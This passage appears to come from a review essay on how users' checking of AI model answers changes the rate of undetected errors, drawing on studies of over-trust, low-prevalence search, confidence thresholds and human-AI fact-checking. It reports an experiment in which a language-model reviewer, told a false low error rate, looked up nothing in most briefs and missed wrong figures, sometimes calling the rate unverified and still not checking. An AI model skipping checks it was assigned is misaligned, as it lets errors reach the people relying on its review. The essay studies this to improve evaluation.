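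Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to records of one clinician's work on 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician got every finding right in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone got every finding right in 14. A difference of two cases is too small to support a conclusion, and the paper presents the exercise only as an illustration, but it shows that an evaluator would need to record success with and without the AI and the time spent on each case.

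### When users trust an assistant too much

Suppose users believe that errors are ten times rarer than they are, but still think some checking is worthwhile. With Lijo's figures, they spend 11.5 minutes less on checking each draft and slightly less on repairs, so they seem to save about 12 minutes. But undetected errors rise from 0.85% to 8.5% of drafts. Including the later damage, users lose an average of 33.5 minutes per draft compared with people who know the true error rate. In general the loss is

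κ·(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

where *m* is the factor by which users underestimate the error rate. Overestimating it by a factor of ten costs only seven minutes, so unjustified suspicion does much less harm than unjustified trust.

The exact figures depend on the formula for the chance of finding an error in a given time, but under any such formula, users who think errors are rarer never have a reason to check for longer.

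This matters after an upgrade because users don't yet know how good the new version is. Suppose it halves defects from 40% to 20% of drafts, but users believe after an enthusiastic launch that only 4% are defective. They will check for about eight minutes instead of 19, and undetected errors will rise fivefold to 4.2% of drafts. If users don't notice the improvement and keep checking for 19 minutes, undetected errors will halve to 0.42%, but they will rise again as users learn to check less. A trial in the first week after release could therefore overestimate or underestimate the eventual rate of undetected errors.

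Lijo tested the effect of over-trust with AI reviewers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked 40 financial briefs, each with nine figures from companies' filings. Twelve of the briefs contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as a loss of three minutes and each undetected error as a loss of ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

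When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught every error. When they gave a false rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed a wrong figure in nine of the 40 (22.5%). Using the stated values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later damage.

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The additional undetected errors arose entirely because the reviewer checked less, not because it was easier to convince. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference, since an error still went undetected in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

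The experiment supports the claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse, but only for one AI model whose instructions spelled out the costs. *Counting the Bandages* is a single-author preprint and reports no new data on people. The experiment does not test whether undetected errors stay constant as an assistant improves. When told the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing. Nine lookups were enough to find any error, whereas people reading a long report can seldom be sure they have checked everything.

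### When errors become rare

As an assistant's errors become rarer, users who mean to check as carefully as before may still miss a larger share of them. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

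Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, which also occurs among radiologists and airport security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that drivers, too, notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays in view until the expert decides to move on. This is an important similarity to checking an assistant's answer.

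People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and begin to do so too quickly, or because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. In an earlier study, researchers tried seven remedies. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, so haste can't be the whole explanation. The only remedy that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms, which for an assistant would mean that users reject more correct answers.

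The baggage result suggests that a more accurate assistant reduces undetected errors by less than a fixed miss rate would predict, not that it leaves users with more of them. If the assistant's error rate fell from 50% to 1% and users' miss rate quadrupled, undetected errors would fall by 92% instead of 98%.

Users may miss a larger share of errors than a study's raters do, and this is a larger problem for studies that deliberately include many wrong answers. Suppose raters miss 20% of errors in a sample where half of the answers are wrong, but the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time in use. Reweighting the sample to match that 1% gives an estimate of two undetected errors per 1,000 answers. If users miss 80% of errors, the true number is eight.

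Adding raters may not reduce the number of undetected errors, because a majority vote misses any error that most raters miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) compares individual labels with the combined labels of a group. Combining labels usually reduced the miss rate. But in one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the group missed an even larger share.

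All of this evidence comes from searches for something visible or from similar labelling tasks. A wrong date in a fluent paragraph may be easier or harder to miss than a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, so an evaluator shouldn't simply multiply a false-approval rate by four.

### Accuracy on the answers that users accept

So far, users have checked each answer according to the assistant's overall error rate. If the assistant states how confident it is in each answer, they can also decide which answers to check. In the setting that Bansal and colleagues study, users accept an answer when the AI's confidence is high enough and otherwise do the task themselves, so the AI's accuracy on the answers they discard doesn't affect the outcome.

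In an example with invented numbers, users accept an answer when the assistant is at least 75% confident. This is the right threshold if *h* is 3 and the assistant's confidence is reliable.

| Per 1,000 answers | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 475 | 736 |
| Confident and wrong | 25 | 64 |
| Unsure and right | 365 | 100 |
| Unsure and wrong | 135 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 83.6% |
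| Net benefit at *h* = 3 | 400 | 544 |

Assistant B is slightly less accurate, but users can accept 800 of its answers instead of 500. It is the better choice for anyone with a weight below 261/39, or about 6.7. Its undetected errors are more than twice as common, and nobody could have predicted this from its accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to produce this kind of improvement and tested them with simulated users who always chose rationally. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the human-AI team's average score, which reflects both mistakes and effort, rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

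The results on real data are much less convincing. For a classifier that predicted deaths in hospital, the new training reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and raised the team's expected score by 0.066. But the expected score relies on the classifier's own confidence, and when the researchers used actual outcomes instead, the team's score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The score based on actual outcomes fell on all four real datasets with both types of classifier. The paper shows that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best teammate, but it doesn't show that its training method reliably finds a better one.

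An upgrade can increase undetected errors just by making an assistant sound more confident, since users will accept more of its answers. An evaluator can look for this by comparing how many wrong answers each version gives with high confidence.

### How people use evidence and suggestions

Users can also get help from a second AI that checks the first one's answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output and focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low.

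| Accuracy of people's verdicts | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Seeing the evidence alone helped people when the assistant was right and made no statistically significant difference when it was wrong. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. An upgrade that adds confident explanations to an assistant's answers could similarly increase undetected errors, even if the answers don't change.

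After more practice, unaided people judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing people the full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced that accuracy. A false-approval rate measured with newly recruited raters may therefore be wrong for experienced users, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

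The effect of users' checking differs across tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects. On questions where the model was unsure, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% of the time after seeing its two most likely answers with explanations, while the model alone was right 37.7% of the time. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right but only by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so they improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching errors.

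The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of all questions, although the model got about 31% wrong. People can sometimes reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one, so 8.9% isn't a strict limit on how many errors they could catch. But if an upgrade corrected mainly the errors that people could have spotted, people would catch few of the remaining ones. The model's confidence would help them little, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. This weakens the case for relying on stated confidence, as the users in Bansal and colleagues' simulations did.

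People can also reject correct AI suggestions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then chose a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them (under-reliance), and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right (over-reliance). Over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

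The 1.7% over-reliance rate is far below the teams' rate of undetected errors because it counts only cases in which they had already found the right answer. In about half of all cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. So in roughly 13% of all cases, teams accepted a wrong answer when they had no answer of their own that they were confident in. Most people who ask an assistant a question are in the same position, so they may miss many errors even if their over-reliance rate is low.

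The players also had to decide whether to let an AI answer some questions without seeing its answer first. They more often erred by trusting it for too long, with 73% of decisions to silence an AI coming later than the best moment. People who are too suspicious of the answers they read can still be too trusting when they don't see the answer first. If an upgrade leads users to delegate whole tasks rather than ask for suggestions, a study of how they judge suggestions will be a poor guide.

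### Whether people adjust their checking

All these studies showed people an answer and asked for a decision. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half of the time, and let them consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did, depending mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

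If such habits are stable, an upgrade can reduce undetected errors. Suppose half of users always check and catch 90% of errors, while the other half never check. Together they miss 55% of errors, however many there are. If the new errors are as easy to spot as the old ones, halving the assistant's errors halves the undetected ones, and a false-approval rate from before the upgrade can still be used. If users instead adjust their checking as Lijo assumes, undetected errors don't fall.

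The evidence doesn't yet show which prediction is more accurate. Six questions with one chatbot give people little chance to learn how often it is wrong. Over several rounds, Gor and colleagues' players did get better at picking the right AI when their two AIs disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27% to 75%. People may therefore check out of habit at first and adjust their checking with experience later, in which case undetected errors would fall after an upgrade and then partly return.

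Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They find that nearly all studies record reliance, while few directly record doubt or checking. Most research therefore can't settle how checking changes the number of undetected errors, because someone who relies on a wrong answer may not have checked it, or may have checked it and missed the error. These two problems have different remedies. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and inconsistent effects, whereas sources that make an answer easier to check more reliably reduce reliance on wrong answers.

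To learn whether users miss errors because they don't check answers or because they check and still miss them, a developer could randomly assign users to the new or old version for several weeks. With the users' consent, it would record how long they spent checking and which sources they opened, then obtain gold labels for a sample of the answers they accepted and rejected. If most undetected errors are in answers users didn't check, the false-approval rate will probably change as trust in the assistant changes. If users check and still miss the errors, the assistant needs to make its answers easier to verify.
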